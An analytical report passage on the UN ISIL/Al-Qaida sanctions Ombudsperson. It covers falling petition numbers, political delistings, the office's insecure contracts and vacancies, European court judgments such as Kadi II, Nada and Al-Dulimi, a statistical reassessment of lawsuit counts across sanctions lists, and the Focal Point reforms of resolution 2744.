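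After Malanjum presented his reports, the Committee took longer to remove petitioners from the list than to refuse them. It confirmed the listing on the day of the presentation in all three refusals, whereas Chekkouri came off the list 63 days after the presentation and Dumont 60 days after. An objection in the Committee delays a removal by 60 days, so the timing suggests that at least one government opposed each man's removal and could not stop it, although the published dates do not prove this.

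### Fewer people apply

The office accepted 66 petitions between the summer of 2010 and January 2016, or about 12 a year, and another 12 in the following year, for a total of 78. By December 2021 the total had reached 99 (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2021), an average of just over four a year since January 2017. The average was about the same over the next three years. The office received no new petitions in the six months to September 2024, and only one in the six months after that.

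The workload fell accordingly. Prost submitted 11 comprehensive reports in the six months to January 2014 (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2014), while Malanjum submitted three in the six months to March 2025.

Malanjum thought one reason was ignorance of the procedure, especially in regions where his office had done little to publicise it. This is plausible, because a listed person's own government is supposed to tell them about the listing but may not bother, or may be unable to find them. He gave talks in Malaysia, published a booklet and raised the subject with the governments of several South-East Asian countries, which account for a number of the listings. His office also briefed officials from Nigeria and Kuwait.

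But lack of publicity does not explain why applications were three times as frequent in the early years, when the office was new and even fewer people could have heard of it. The people most eager to apply had probably done so by 2017. Many of the rest may be fighting, in hiding or dead, and some presumably still support ISIL or Al-Qaida and could not honestly deny it.

The decline is therefore weak evidence of whether listed people accept or reject the review. The list had 341 names in November 2025, and no new case began in the 13 months between the two most recent petitions that Malanjum reported, although he returned one repeat request because it contained nothing new.

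### Other ways off the list

Names can also come off the list without going through the Ombudsperson, and in recent years another route has been quicker. In the summer of 2010, just as Prost was starting work, the Committee finished a Council-ordered review of the whole list and removed 45 of 488 names. It did this without an independent reviewer. The Ombudsperson process took several years to remove as many.

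Since then the Committee has reviewed part of the list each year, and these reviews can prompt a designating state to withdraw its accusation. The United Nations release *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes 5 Entries* announced five removals that designating states requested after the 2020 review. The release is dated 3 January 2021, but the year was evidently 2022. The Committee removed as many names that day as usually come off the list through the Ombudsperson's office in more than two years. Between February 2018 and March 2025, 15 people were removed through the office, or about two a year.

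A delisting request from a designating state is powerful because reverse consensus has applied to it since 2011. The state does not have to explain to an independent person why it made the accusation or why it later changed its mind.

The most prominent removals of recent years were political. In November 2025 the Security Council took Syria's president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, off the list. He had led Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, an armed group that grew out of Al-Nusrah Front, once Al-Qaida's branch in Syria, and overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The group came off the list in February 2026. Governments that wanted to deal with the new Syria had a strong practical reason to support al-Sharaa's removal, because his listing required them to freeze his assets and refuse him entry.

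Three more people, all listed for ties to Al-Nusrah Front, were removed from the list on 24 October 2026. They were removed because the designating state asked for it, according to a UN press release reprinted in Mr. Sanctions' *October 26, 2026* (2026), a sanctions blog post. The release does not name that state or explain its request.

The most likely reason for the three removals is that Al-Nusrah Front had lost its own place on the list, not that anyone had found new evidence about the men. All three entries now described the group as "formerly listed". Shafi al-Ajmi, a Kuwaiti who had raised money for the group, left prison under a pardon in November 2023. The Committee completed a review of his entry a year later and kept him on the list, so his release had evidently not been enough. Bassam al-Hasri and Iyad Khalil had led the group in southern and coastal Syria, and the most recent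 locations in their entries dated from 2016.

This does not make the removals wrong, since it makes little sense to sanction someone for raising money for a group that is no longer under sanctions. But a listed person whose government or former movement becomes useful to the Council may come off the list without having to answer for his conduct, while Chekkouri and Dumont had to go through a 14-month examination. The Ombudsperson gives a fair hearing to people without powerful backers, but has no say when governments act on behalf of others.

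### The Ombudsperson's job security

The Secretary-General appoints the Ombudsperson after consulting the Committee, as he did with Kipfer, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 24 May 2018 from the Secretary-General* (2018). The governments whose decisions are under review therefore have a say in who reviews them. Governments also choose their own judges, but judges usually have secure posts once appointed.

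The Ombudsperson works as a consultant. Malanjum reported in March 2025 that his position had become more uncertain because his contract depended on budget approval, and the UN could not guarantee funding for longer periods. His contract was shorter than both the office's three-year mandate and his own reappointment, which ran until February 2027.

Malanjum's staff belong to the UN Secretariat, which also serves the Committee. He acknowledged that the Secretariat had become more willing to let him manage them, but wrote that he still did not have full autonomy. The Secretariat's measures had not solved what he called the "underlying structural problems", a point he had already made to the Committee in November 2023. He also worried about who would protect the staff's independence when the post was empty, since the office has no deputy.

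He reminded governments that they should not "attempt to influence or coax" the Ombudsperson towards a result, and that he could not tell them which way he was leaning before he submitted a report. Such a specific warning suggests that some governments had tried, although he accused none. There is no public evidence that an Ombudsperson ever changed a recommendation under pressure. But an Ombudsperson whose next contract depends on a budget controlled by governments would have a reason to do so, and petitioners know it.

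### Gaps between Ombudspersons

The worst interruption began when Marchi-Uhel left on 7 August 2017. The post stayed vacant for more than nine months, until Kipfer's appointment on 24 May 2018 (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2018). The time limits for governments and the Committee are of little help to a petitioner when there is no Ombudsperson to write the report. When a new petition arrived during the vacancy, the staff could only begin gathering information informally.

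The next change of Ombudsperson was quicker. Kipfer's term ended in December 2021, when the office's mandate was also due to expire, and Malanjum was appointed in January 2022, according to European Sanctions' *New UN ISIL & Al-Qaida sanctions Ombudsperson appointed* (2022).

Malanjum tried to prevent another long gap by submitting his resignation on 4 March 2025, almost seven months before it took effect on 1 October, so that the Secretariat had time to find a successor. He also warned the person whose petition he had just accepted of his departure. If that case had followed the timetable of most of the previous six, information gathering would have lasted until September and the dialogue until January 2026, after he had left.

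He did not explain in his report to the Council why he resigned 16 months early. The report describes the insecure contract, the missing travel money and the slow translations. These problems may have contributed to his decision, but that is a guess, and he may have had personal reasons.

The Committee approved his successor, the Cameroonian judge Vera Ngassa, in October 2025, the month his resignation took effect. The Sun Newspaper's *Cameroonian born, Vera Ngassa appointed UNSC Ombudsperson* celebrated the appointment as a recognition of African excellence. She is the first Ombudsperson from Africa. She inherited problems with contracts and staffing that had lasted through several predecessors.

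### What became of Emmerson's recommendations

The Council has adopted some of the changes that Emmerson proposed in 2012 to make the office more like a court:

| Emmerson's recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Make the Ombudsperson's decisions final | The Council kept its power to reject them but has not used it |
| Extend the mandate by at least three years at a time | The Council extended it by three years in 2024 |
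| Publish full reasons for every decision | Petitioners have received a redacted report since 2024, but the public has not |
| Require proof on the balance of probabilities | Malanjum was still using the "reasonable and credible basis" test in 2024 |
| Require governments to say whether they hold material that helps the petitioner | Governments still choose what to share |
| Exclude suspect statements unless the designating state can rule out torture | Prost gave no weight to material she found had come from torture, but did not put the burden of proof on the state |

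The Council accepted changes that left governments in control of the list and their secrets, but not those that would have reduced that control. A longer mandate and a better explanation after the decision are improvements, but neither would have helped a petitioner answer a hidden allegation while the case was still open.

Some of Malanjum's own proposals were more modest, and governments were slow to act on those too. He asked the Committee to update its narrative summary when a petition failed, because his review might have shown that parts of the summary were wrong or out of date. Without an update, the petitioner would have to answer the same text when petitioning again. He also wanted all the governments involved in a repeat petition to see the earlier report. The five permanent members already had access to it, but the Committee's ten temporary members and the petitioner's own government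 might not.

In October 2024, the Ombudsperson and the Committee's chair discussed publishing redacted reports on successful petitions. The Ombudsperson intended to continue the discussion with the next chair, but the Committee still had none at the end of March 2025.

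## Court judgments after the Ombudsperson existed

No court has held that the Ombudsperson is equivalent to a court. In January 2010, before anyone held the post, the UK Supreme Court found that listed people still lacked a judicial remedy, and the EU's courts said the same in 2010 and 2013. From 2015, people on the 1267 list lost some important cases, but not because judges had decided to leave the matter to the UN.

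Judges had a recognised way of doing that, called *Solange* reasoning, from the German for "as long as". *Falling Short* (Tzanakopoulos, 2013) traced it to Germany's Constitutional Court, which at first reviewed European Community measures for as long as the Community did not protect basic rights as well as Germany did. The court stopped once the Community's protection had improved enough. Lord Mance left this approach open in *Ahmed*, where he suggested that access to an international tribunal could have been enough to save the British order.

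### The General Court's refusal in 2010

Yassin Kadi's second case tested the idea within months of Kimberly Prost's arrival as the first Ombudsperson. In February 2009 he had challenged the European Commission's regulation of 28 November 2008, which kept him on the EU list after the Commission had invited his comments. The case went to the General Court, which had dismissed his first claim in 2005 under its earlier name.

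According to the Council of the European Union's *Judgment of the EU General Court in Case T-85/09 KADI II* (2010), the judges thought that criticisms of the higher court's 2008 ruling were "not entirely without foundation", but they felt bound to follow it. They read it as requiring them to examine the evidence behind the Committee's decision. The Commission wanted them to check only that it had heard Kadi and had made no obvious mistake, which they said would be a "simulacrum" of review. They also asked whether a freeze that had lasted nearly ten years could still count as a temporary precaution.

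On 30 September 2010 the General Court of the European Union annulled the regulation freezing Kadi's funds, as far as it concerned him. In its press release, *The General Court annuls the regulation freezing Yassin Abdullah Kadi's funds* (2010), the court explained that the Commission had respected his rights "only in the most formal and superficial sense". The Commission had refused him even minimal access to the evidence against him and had made no real effort to answer the evidence he offered.

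The judges gave four reasons why the Ombudsperson did not change this:

- The Security Council had not created an independent body to decide questions of law and fact.
- Removal from the list still required consensus in the Committee.
- The designating state alone decided what evidence the listed person could see.
- Nobody had to tell the person which state that was.

Reverse consensus later resolved the 2010 ruling's objection about consensus, and the 2012 rule change partly resolved its objection about the designating state's identity. The other two objections still applied. The court therefore judged a weaker office than the one that exists now, and Eckert and colleagues expected the appeal to show whether the stronger version would satisfy the judges.

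The Commission, the Council of the EU and the United Kingdom appealed in December 2010. A General Court judgment annulling a regulation takes effect only after any appeal has failed, so Kadi's money stayed frozen during the appeal even though he had won in the General Court.

### *Nada v. Switzerland*

The next major ruling came on 12 September 2012, when the European Court of Human Rights decided the case of Youssef Nada, the businessman whom the Swiss travel ban had confined to an Italian enclave. The court, which sits in Strasbourg, applies the European Convention on Human Rights and is separate from the EU.

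The judges found that Switzerland had violated his right to respect for his private and family life. They thought the Swiss authorities had some freedom in how they applied the ban and had not tried hard enough to adapt it to his situation. Switzerland had also closed its criminal investigation in 2005 but did not tell the Committee the outcome until September 2009. Because the judges found that Switzerland had this freedom, they did not have to decide whether the UN Charter took priority over the Convention. They also found that Switzerland had violated his right to an effective remedy, since the Swiss courts had declined to examine the substance of his complaint.

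Switzerland pointed to the Ombudsperson as a sign that the UN was improving. But Nada had come off the list three months before the Security Council created the office, so the judges left the Ombudsperson out of their reasoning, as Tzanakopoulos noted. They did repeat the Swiss Federal Court's view that the UN offered no effective remedy even after its most recent reforms. The Swiss court had said this in 2007, when the most recent reform was the Focal Point.

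Nada's delisting did not end his case. The European Court of Human Rights held that he remained a victim until the national authorities acknowledged the breach and offered him redress, neither of which the Ombudsperson can do.

### Kadi leaves the list

On 5 October 2012 the Committee removed Kadi from the 1267 list after considering his request through the Ombudsperson (United Nations, *Security Council Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Deletes Entry of Yasin Abdullah Ezzedine Qadi*, 2012). The Committee's chair, the German ambassador Peter Wittig, said that Prost had recommended the removal (Associated Press, *UN removes Saudi businessman from blacklist*, 2012). The European Commission (2012) deleted his name from the EU list on 11 October, five days before the Court of Justice heard the appeal.

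Kadi's petition to the Ombudsperson took less than a year, while his second lawsuit took almost four years and five months from filing to final judgment. His funds had already been released by the time the court ruled.

The delisting also spared European governments a choice between their courts and the UN Charter, without settling the legal question behind it.

### The Advocate General's advice

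Before the Court of Justice decides a major case, one of its Advocates General usually gives an independent opinion, which the judges are free to reject. *Opinion of Advocate General Bot* (2013) made the fullest case yet by a European legal officer for trusting the UN process. Bot agreed that judges could review the regulation, but he wanted them to be strict only about procedure. They should make sure that the Commission had given Kadi specific reasons and considered his reply, but intervene on the facts only if there was a manifest error.

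Some of his arguments concerned the nature of the sanctions. He thought the Security Council was better placed than judges to decide who threatened international security, and that the choice of whom to sanction was partly strategic. He answered the General Court's concern about the length of the freeze by asking why prevention should end before the threat did.

His other main argument was that the procedure was no longer purely diplomatic, because the Ombudsperson examined cases independently and insisted on a reasonable and credible basis for each listing. He concluded that EU institutions could presume the Committee's listings were justified unless the listed person could show a flagrant mistake. He accepted that the office was "not a judicial body", but thought it would be paradoxical for the court to ignore an improvement that its 2008 judgment had brought about. He also warned that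 states might share less with the Committee if they expected it to pass their secrets to the EU.

This argument is weak because the Commission adopted the disputed regulation in November 2008, more than a year before the Security Council created the Ombudsperson's office. No Ombudsperson had therefore examined the listing that Bot wanted the judges to presume was sound. When one later did, she recommended removal. Bot mentioned the delisting but still advised the court to dismiss Kadi's claim, partly because Kadi had not shown that the threat had ended.

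The Ombudsperson examines only the listings that people challenge. Her work gives reason to trust a listing she has reviewed and recommended keeping, but it gives much less reason to trust the hundreds of others.

### The Court of Justice's method

On appeal, the United Kingdom and 13 other EU member states, half of the total, asked the court to overturn the 2010 ruling. They included Austria, Denmark, Finland and the Netherlands, which belonged to the like-minded group that had campaigned for fairer UN procedures. The 14 governments described the creation of the Ombudsperson as a decisive new departure and stressed that a single Committee member could no longer block a removal.

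Thirteen judges rejected the appeals on 18 July 2013. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2013) sets out how the EU should handle a name from the 1267 list, and how judges should review the result:

1. The EU authority gives the person the Committee's summary of reasons. For a first listing, it can do so afterwards, but if it intends to keep someone on the list, it must do so before it decides.
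2. The person replies, and the authority examines the reply carefully and impartially. If necessary, it asks the Committee, and through it the designating state, for more information.
3. If the person sues, the judges check whether each reason is detailed and specific enough to answer.
4. The authority has to show that the reasons are well founded. The person does not have to prove his innocence.
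5. The judges can ask the authority for evidence, including confidential evidence, and it cannot refuse them on grounds of secrecy.
6. If the authority does not want the person to see some of the evidence, the judges decide whether it has good grounds. If it does not, it must disclose the evidence or do without it.
7. If the grounds are good, the judges look for a compromise, such as giving the person a summary. They also consider whether the evidence deserves less weight because he could not answer it.
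8. The listing stands if at least one reason is specific, substantiated and sufficient by itself. Otherwise the judges annul it.

The Court of Justice found that the General Court had wrongly treated almost all the allegations as too vague and wrongly faulted the Commission for withholding evidence it never had. The United States had proposed Kadi's name, and the Commission had received only the Committee's summary. The Court of Justice held that failing to disclose evidence that only the UN or another state possesses does not by itself violate a person's rights. But judges must decide on the material before them and must disregard any reason that nobody can support.

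They then went through the five allegations against Kadi:

| Allegation | Kadi's answer | The court's finding |
|---|---|---|
| He founded and directed the Muwafaq Foundation, which joined Al-Qaida in 2001 | It was a relief charity that had stopped work by 1998 | No evidence linked the charity to Al-Qaida |
| In 1992 he hired Shafiq al-Ayadi, an associate of bin Laden, to run its European offices | The work was helping refugees, and he had no reason to suspect al-Ayadi | Perhaps enough for a listing in 2002, but too old to justify one in 2008 |
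| A militant leader said in 1995 that the charity had supported fighters in Bosnia | He did not know the man and had never supported the fighters | Nothing allowed the judges to test the statement |
| Plotters may have met at a Sarajevo bank in which he held shares | It was a commercial investment, and audits had found nothing | No evidence of the meetings |
| His Albanian companies passed money to extremists | He denied it | Too vague, with no companies, dates or extremists named |

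The court found that the EU had not supported the accusations against Kadi after he answered them in detail, but it did not say that he was innocent.

The judges treated unsupported allegations and old conduct much as Prost did. The main difference is that they asked whether the EU had been entitled to keep Kadi on its list in November 2008, whereas Prost looked at the case as it stood in 2012.

The Kadi II judgment protects people best when the evidence never reaches Europe, and its protection is less certain when a government produces a secret file. Maya Lester, one of Kadi's barristers, pointed out in *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (European Sanctions, 2013) that the court had not ruled out deciding a case on material the listed person never sees. A petitioner before the Ombudsperson faces the same danger, and the Ombudsperson, unlike a judge, cannot overrule a government's claim that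 a document must stay secret.

### What the court said about the Ombudsperson

The Court of Justice devoted one paragraph to whether the UN process was good enough. It held that full review was "all the more essential" because the UN procedures, despite improvements, still did not guarantee effective judicial protection. It did not discuss reverse consensus, Prost's record or Kadi's removal from the list through her office.

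The court cited *Nada* as its authority, but this was weak support because the Strasbourg judges had repeated a Swiss assessment from 2007 and had not examined the Ombudsperson at all. The governments had made a serious argument about the 2011 reform and deserved a fuller answer.

The court gave a better reason in the next paragraph of its judgment, where it said that effective protection must let a person obtain a court's declaration that the listing was unlawful. The law then treats the listing as if it had never existed. Such a declaration can restore the person's reputation and provide some reparation for the harm. The Ombudsperson cannot give one because she does not rule on whether the original listing was justified.

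On that test, making the Ombudsperson's decisions binding, as Ben Emmerson had proposed, would probably not satisfy the EU courts. The office would also need the power to declare that a listing had been wrong from the start. The Security Council could hardly meet the test without creating something very like a court.

### *Al-Dulimi* and the Iraq list

On 21 June 2016 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland again, in *Al-Dulimi and Montana Management Inc. v. Switzerland*. This case concerned a separate UN list with no Ombudsperson, which names people and companies linked to Saddam Hussein's government. The UN had identified Khalaf al-Dulimi as head of finance for the Iraqi secret services. Switzerland froze his assets and those of a company he managed, and planned to transfer them to a development fund for Iraq. The Swiss courts confirmed that both names were on the UN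 list but would not examine whether they belonged there.

By 15 votes to 2, the judges held that this violated the right of access to a court. They reasoned that if the Security Council wants to prevent national judges from reviewing a listing, it should say so clearly. The resolution on Iraq did not say this, so Switzerland could obey it and still let its courts make sure the listing was not arbitrary.

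The Strasbourg test, which checks for arbitrariness, is less demanding than the review in *Kadi*, where the EU had to substantiate at least one reason for the listing, but it still requires a national court to look at the merits. Since the Strasbourg judges saw no conflict between the resolution and the Convention, they did not decide whether the UN's procedures offered equivalent protection. The court could not have settled that question for the Ombudsperson in either case, because *Nada* concerned a listing that ended before the office existed and *Al-Dulimi* concerned the Iraq sanctions list, which the office does not cover.

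### *Youssef* in the UK Supreme Court

Hani Youssef, the Egyptian in London who was one of the claimants in *Ahmed*, returned to the UK Supreme Court with a different complaint. In 2005, Britain had placed a hold on the proposal to list him and then lifted it, which allowed the listing to go through. He argued that the Foreign Secretary should not have lifted the hold, because other members of the Committee may have relied on evidence obtained by torture.

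The court unanimously dismissed Youssef's appeal on 27 January 2016. The Foreign Secretary had not relied on such evidence himself, and the judges held that he did not have to investigate what had persuaded the other governments. They also held that he needed only reasonable grounds to suspect that Youssef was associated with Al-Qaida, and did not have to find this more likely than not.

This judgment was a defeat for people on the list, especially because it lets a British minister support a listing without knowing whether other governments' evidence was obtained by torture. But it does not show that British judges had come to accept the Ombudsperson as a substitute for a court, because they were reviewing a minister's diplomatic decision from 2005, whereas in *Ahmed* they had reviewed a domestic order that froze people's assets.

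### Who won before and after 2013

Most of the people who won early cases in the EU courts in Luxembourg did so because the EU had not given them reasons or a hearing, so the rulings did not show that the accusations were false. Omar Othman, the preacher better known as Abu Qatada, won on those grounds in June 2009, as Tzanou and Droubi recount in *Case T-318/01, Omar Mohammed Othman v. Council of the European Union*.

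Several people also won after the 2013 judgment. In March 2014 the General Court held that the Commission had failed to properly review Youssef's EU listing. In 2015 it annulled the listings of al-Ayadi, whom Kadi had hired, and of Abdulbasit Abdulrahim, a Libyan living in Britain. The General Court had closed both cases because the men were no longer on the list, but the Court of Justice revived the cases in 2013 so that the men could seek a declaration that their listings had been unlawful.

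Other applicants lost their cases. In October 2015 the General Court dismissed a claim by Al-Bashir al-Faqih, two other men and the Sanabel Relief Agency, a charity in Britain. The Committee had linked all four to a Libyan armed group. The Court of Justice rejected their appeal in June 2017. This al-Faqih is not Saad al-Faqih, the Saudi dissident whose removal Prost recommended. In December 2016 the General Court also dismissed a claim by Mohammed al-Ghabra, another of the claimants in *Ahmed*.

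| Decided | Case | Court | Result for the listed person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | *Kadi* | Court of Justice | Won |
| 2009 | *Othman* | Court of First Instance | Won |
| 2010 | *Ahmed* | UK Supreme Court | Won |
| 2010 | *Kadi II* | General Court | Won |
| 2012 | *Nada* | European Court of Human Rights | Won |
| July 2013 | *Kadi II* | Court of Justice | Won |
| 2014 | *Yusef* (Youssef's EU case) | General Court | Won |
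| 2015 | *Abdulrahim* | General Court | Won |
| 2015 | *Ayadi* | General Court | Won |
| 2016 | *Youssef* | UK Supreme Court | Lost |
| 2016 | *Al-Dulimi* (Iraq list) | European Court of Human Rights | Won |
| 2016 | *Al-Ghabra* | General Court | Lost |
| 2017 | *Al-Faqih* | Court of Justice | Lost |

The table covers only the leading cases. It shows a change around 2015 or 2016, some years after the Security Council strengthened the Ombudsperson.

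The Court of Justice refused to relax its review in 2013, so deference to the Ombudsperson cannot explain why claimants lost in the EU courts. Under the Court's method, a claim fails only if the judges find at least one good reason for the listing. The Ombudsperson may have affected the outcomes indirectly by removing people with strong cases from the list, which left weaker cases for the courts. Eckert and colleagues found that many people dropped their lawsuits after the Committee delisted them. But Kadi, Abdulrahim and al-Ayadi all continued their cases after leaving the list and won.

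Better procedure in Brussels is an explanation that fits the dates more closely. In December 2009 the EU adopted rules for giving listed people the Committee's reasons and considering their replies. Youssef, Abdulrahim and al-Ayadi had all sued by 2010, over freezes imposed before those rules or in their first months. Al-Faqih's group sued in 2011 and al-Ghabra in 2013, when the Commission had reason to expect judges to test its evidence.

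Al-Ghabra's two cases are the most useful comparison because they concerned the same UN listing. He won in *Ahmed* in 2010 because he had no effective way to challenge the listing before a judge. In 2016, judges in Luxembourg examined the reasons for the listing and ruled against him. The courts and laws were different, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that European judges were willing to uphold a 1267 listing once they could review it themselves.

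## Lawsuits compared across sanctions lists with and without an Ombudsperson

After Al-Bashir al-Faqih and his fellow claimants lost their appeal in June 2017, lawsuits over the 1267 list seem to have stopped. People and companies on other sanctions lists, who cannot go to the Ombudsperson, kept suing. If the Ombudsperson caused this difference, that would be good evidence that listed people accept the UN's own review.

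Biersteker and van den Herik make this argument from a count of 50 legal challenges to UN listings that ended between 2000 and 2023. Their appendix names every case, so the totals can be split by period:

| Year of the judgment | All challenges | 1267 list | Other lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2010 | 19 | 18 | 1 |
| 2011 to 2017 | 18 | 14 | 4 |
| 2018 to 2023 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| **Total** | **50** | **32** | **18** |

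The 1267 list accounted for 95% of the court challenges before the Ombudsperson started work and 45% (14 of 31) afterwards. Biersteker and van den Herik think the absence of 1267 cases since 2017 suggests that the office works well and that courts increasingly recognise it as a legitimate place to seek redress. They add that some courts have refused to hear people who had not yet gone to the Ombudsperson, but do not name the courts.

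### How unlikely is a run of 13?

In August 2025 the UN's lists had 879 names, and 536 of them, or 61%, were outside the Ombudsperson's mandate. If lawsuits were in proportion to the size of the lists, about five of the 13 recent cases would have concerned the 1267 list. The chance that none did would be 0.61 to the power of 13, or about 0.2%.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the calculation treats the cases as independent. One successful suit encourages people in the same position to sue, and the appendix sometimes counts a judgment and the appeal against it as two cases.

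The comparison also treats everyone on a list as equally likely to sue. A bank with money frozen in Frankfurt has a lot to gain from a judgment and can afford lawyers. An ISIL commander in hiding probably has no European bank account and would take a risk by contacting a lawyer.

The Security Council split the Taliban list from the 1267 list in 2011 and left it without an Ombudsperson. The appendix contains no cases about the Taliban list. The comparison is rough, because Taliban leaders may have had even less to gain from a European court than people linked to Al-Qaida. But it shows that a list of militants can attract no lawsuits even when it has no Ombudsperson, which makes the lack of lawsuits over the 1267 list less surprising.

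### Who had listed the claimants

More seriously, many of the 13 cases do not seem to be about UN listings. Seven concern Iran, three concern Libya, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Central African Republic and North Korea account for one each. EU courts decided all but one, which François Bozizé, the former president of the Central African Republic, brought in Bangui.

The EU applies the UN's sanctions but also adds names of its own. People listed only by the EU could not petition the Ombudsperson even if the office covered every UN list, so their lawsuits are not evidence of what happens when a UN list has no Ombudsperson.

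For example, the EU froze the funds of Bank Refah Kargaran, an Iranian bank, in 2010 and 2011 as part of measures to put pressure on Iran over its nuclear programme, according to the press release *Bank Refah Kargaran v Council* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2020). The bank sued for damages, which the Ombudsperson cannot award, and lost. The EU also appears to have acted on its own when it listed the other Iranian claimants, including Bank Mellat, Bank Tejarat and the National Iranian Tanker Company.

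The same is probably true of the Libyan African Investment Company, or LAICO. The EU delisted it in 2022 after the General Court found that it did not meet the criteria in the EU's Libya regulation, according to Global Sanctions' *UK removes Libyan Arab African Investment Company from sanctions list* (2026). Britain followed in June 2026 without giving reasons. Neither removal seems to have depended on a UN decision.

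The appendix also leaves out three similar cases from the EU General Court. Abdel Majid al-Gaoud (2021) and the Russian businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin (2022) each challenged their place on an EU list for Libya, and *John Numbi v Council of the European Union* (2021) concerned EU sanctions over the Congo. If only UN listings count, it was probably right to leave these three out, but then the Iranian companies and LAICO should also be left out. If EU listings count, the total should be higher than 13.

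The appendix also treats appeals inconsistently. It lists Al-Faqih's second lawsuit twice, once for the General Court's judgment and once for the appeal. It lists Yassin Kadi's two EU lawsuits only once each, because it omits the lower court's judgments of 2005 and 2010.

These choices matter a great deal when the numbers are so small. The following table repeats the calculation with the doubtful cases removed one group at a time:

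| Cases counted since 2017 | Number | Expected from the 1267 list | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases in the appendix | 13 | 5.1 | 0.2% |
| Without the seven Iranian cases | 6 | 2.3 | 5% |
| Also without LAICO | 5 | 2.0 | 8% |
| Also counting Aisha Qadhafi's lawsuit and its appeal as one case | 4 | 1.6 | 14% |

A result with a 14% chance of happening by luck is weak evidence. Removing the same eight Iranian and LAICO cases from the longer period also raises the headline figure, the 1267 list's share of challenges after the office opened, from 45% to 61% (14 of 23).

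### Why the 1267 lawsuits stopped

The number of 1267 cases still fell, whatever was happening on the other lists. Courts decided 14 in the seven years to 2017 and none in the next six.

Filing dates are more informative than judgment dates because a case can take years. Judging by the EU case numbers, which include the year of filing, only al-Faqih's group and Mohammed al-Ghabra clearly began new EU cases over the 1267 list after Kimberly Prost took office. New lawsuits therefore became rare at about the time the Ombudsperson became available, as we would expect if Biersteker and van den Herik's explanation is right.

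But the EU's procedural reforms of December 2009 had removed the easiest ground for winning a lawsuit, and many of the people most willing to sue had already done so. The courts' influence is also hard to separate from the Ombudsperson's, since both offered something better than the old procedure within about two years.

The office may also have reduced the number of lawsuits by removing likely claimants from the list. Charities and companies had brought several of the early cases, and all 28 entities that successfully petitioned the Ombudsperson were off the list by February 2018. The people who remained were probably less able or willing to go to court. Reducing lawsuits in this way would be an achievement for the office, but would not mean that those still on the list regard its review as fair.

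### Aisha Qadhafi

Aisha Qadhafi, the daughter of the former Libyan leader Muammar Qadhafi, is the clearest example of someone who sued because she had no Ombudsperson. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Libya in February 2011, and the UN listing subjected her to a travel ban and an asset freeze. She sued the EU in 2014 and again in 2019, by which time she was living in Oman, according to the EU General Court.

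The General Court ruled in her favour in April 2021. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU General Court lifts sanctions against daughter of Muammar Qaddafi*, the judges held that a reference to her UN listing did not tell her the individual and specific reasons for keeping her under sanctions. The EU could cite the UN's reasons, but it had to establish that they had a solid factual basis. In 2015 it had sent her a letter saying that she had called, in public statements from 2011 and 2013, for the overthrow of Libya's new authorities, but the court did not find this enough to uphold the measures.

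The EU courts had developed much the same approach for the 1267 list. The Council of the EU appealed, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) rejected the appeal on 20 April 2023.

The EU court in Luxembourg could not take her off the UN list, so she also applied to the Focal Point, the UN Secretariat office that forwards delisting requests. The Libyan government supported her, and in October 2023 the UN's Libya sanctions committee lifted her travel ban but left the asset freeze in place.

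Her request was evidently not her first. The United Nations' *2023 informal report of the Focal Point for De-listing* does not name petitioners, but it records one successful request for removal from the Libya list that year, almost certainly hers. Both people who applied for removal from that list in 2023 had applied before.

Biersteker and van den Herik treat the case as a sign of what happens when people have no access to independent review. It supports them on one important point, since without an Ombudsperson she depended on governments, including the one that had replaced her father's. An Ombudsperson could have recommended her removal without Libya's support. But she might have gone to court anyway, since Kadi continued his lawsuit even after the Ombudsperson process had succeeded.

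### What the Focal Point can do

The Focal Point received 122 delisting requests in the 17 years to the end of 2023. By then, one request from a person on the Iraq list had been pending since 2014 because governments kept asking for more time to review it. The Ombudsperson's recent cases took about 14 months.

People nevertheless used the two offices at a similar rate. The Focal Point received 32 requests between 2018 and 2023, or about five a year, and the Ombudsperson received about four a year. Relative to the size of the lists in 2025, each office received roughly one request a year per hundred names. If many people on the 1267 list had petitioned the Ombudsperson instead of suing, they would probably have petitioned more often than people with only the Focal Point. The rates show no such difference, though the numbers are small.

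The Security Council enlarged the Focal Point's role in resolution 2744 of July 2024. The United States and Malta wrote the resolution, which passed unanimously. Security Council Report's *Sanctions* (2024), by an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, describes a new procedure that resembles the Ombudsperson's until the final stages:

| | Original Focal Point | Focal Point under resolution 2744 | Ombudsperson |
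|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Forwards the request to governments | Up to 4 months | 4 to 6 months |
| Dialogue with the petitioner | None | 2 months | 2 to 4 months |
| Report to the sanctions committee | None on the merits | Sets out the main arguments | Sets out the main arguments and makes a recommendation |
| If one committee member opposes removal | The name stays on the list | The name stays on the list | The name comes off after 60 days if the Ombudsperson recommended removal, unless the Council votes otherwise |

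Under the resolution, the Focal Point "will not make a recommendation on the petition". Reverse consensus applies only to a recommendation, so a removal still needs the agreement of the whole committee. Suppose the new Focal Point finds that a committee has confused a Congolese trader with an arms dealer of the same name. It can report every fact that points to the mistake, but it cannot recommend his removal, and a single government can keep him listed without answering the report.

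Switzerland secured one improvement during the negotiations. Under an earlier draft, the committee would have decided on a request only if one of its members or another government involved recommended delisting. The final text requires only that one of them recommend a decision on the request, without having to take a side. This makes it harder for governments to block a request by ignoring it. Biersteker and van den Herik want members to make sure that every request reaches a decision.

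According to a UN budget committee, the resolution also moved the post outside the Secretariat. The Secretary-General now appoints the Focal Point after consulting a new working group of all 15 Council members. This could give the office more independence, but UN DPPA's job advertisement, *Focal Point for de-listing* (2024), offered a consultancy, the same kind of contract that left the Ombudsperson's position insecure.

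### The empty post

The Council asked the Secretary-General to appoint the new Focal Point by October 2024, but the post was still vacant more than a year after that deadline. Biersteker and van den Herik blame disagreements among the permanent members.

On 22 December 2025, at a public meeting of the working group, Switzerland complained on behalf of itself and ten other European states that the vacancy harmed the rights of people on the lists (Permanent Mission of Switzerland to the United Nations, *Annual Open Briefing*, 2025). The working group had at least agreed on guidelines for the office, which the sanctions committees could adopt in the meantime.

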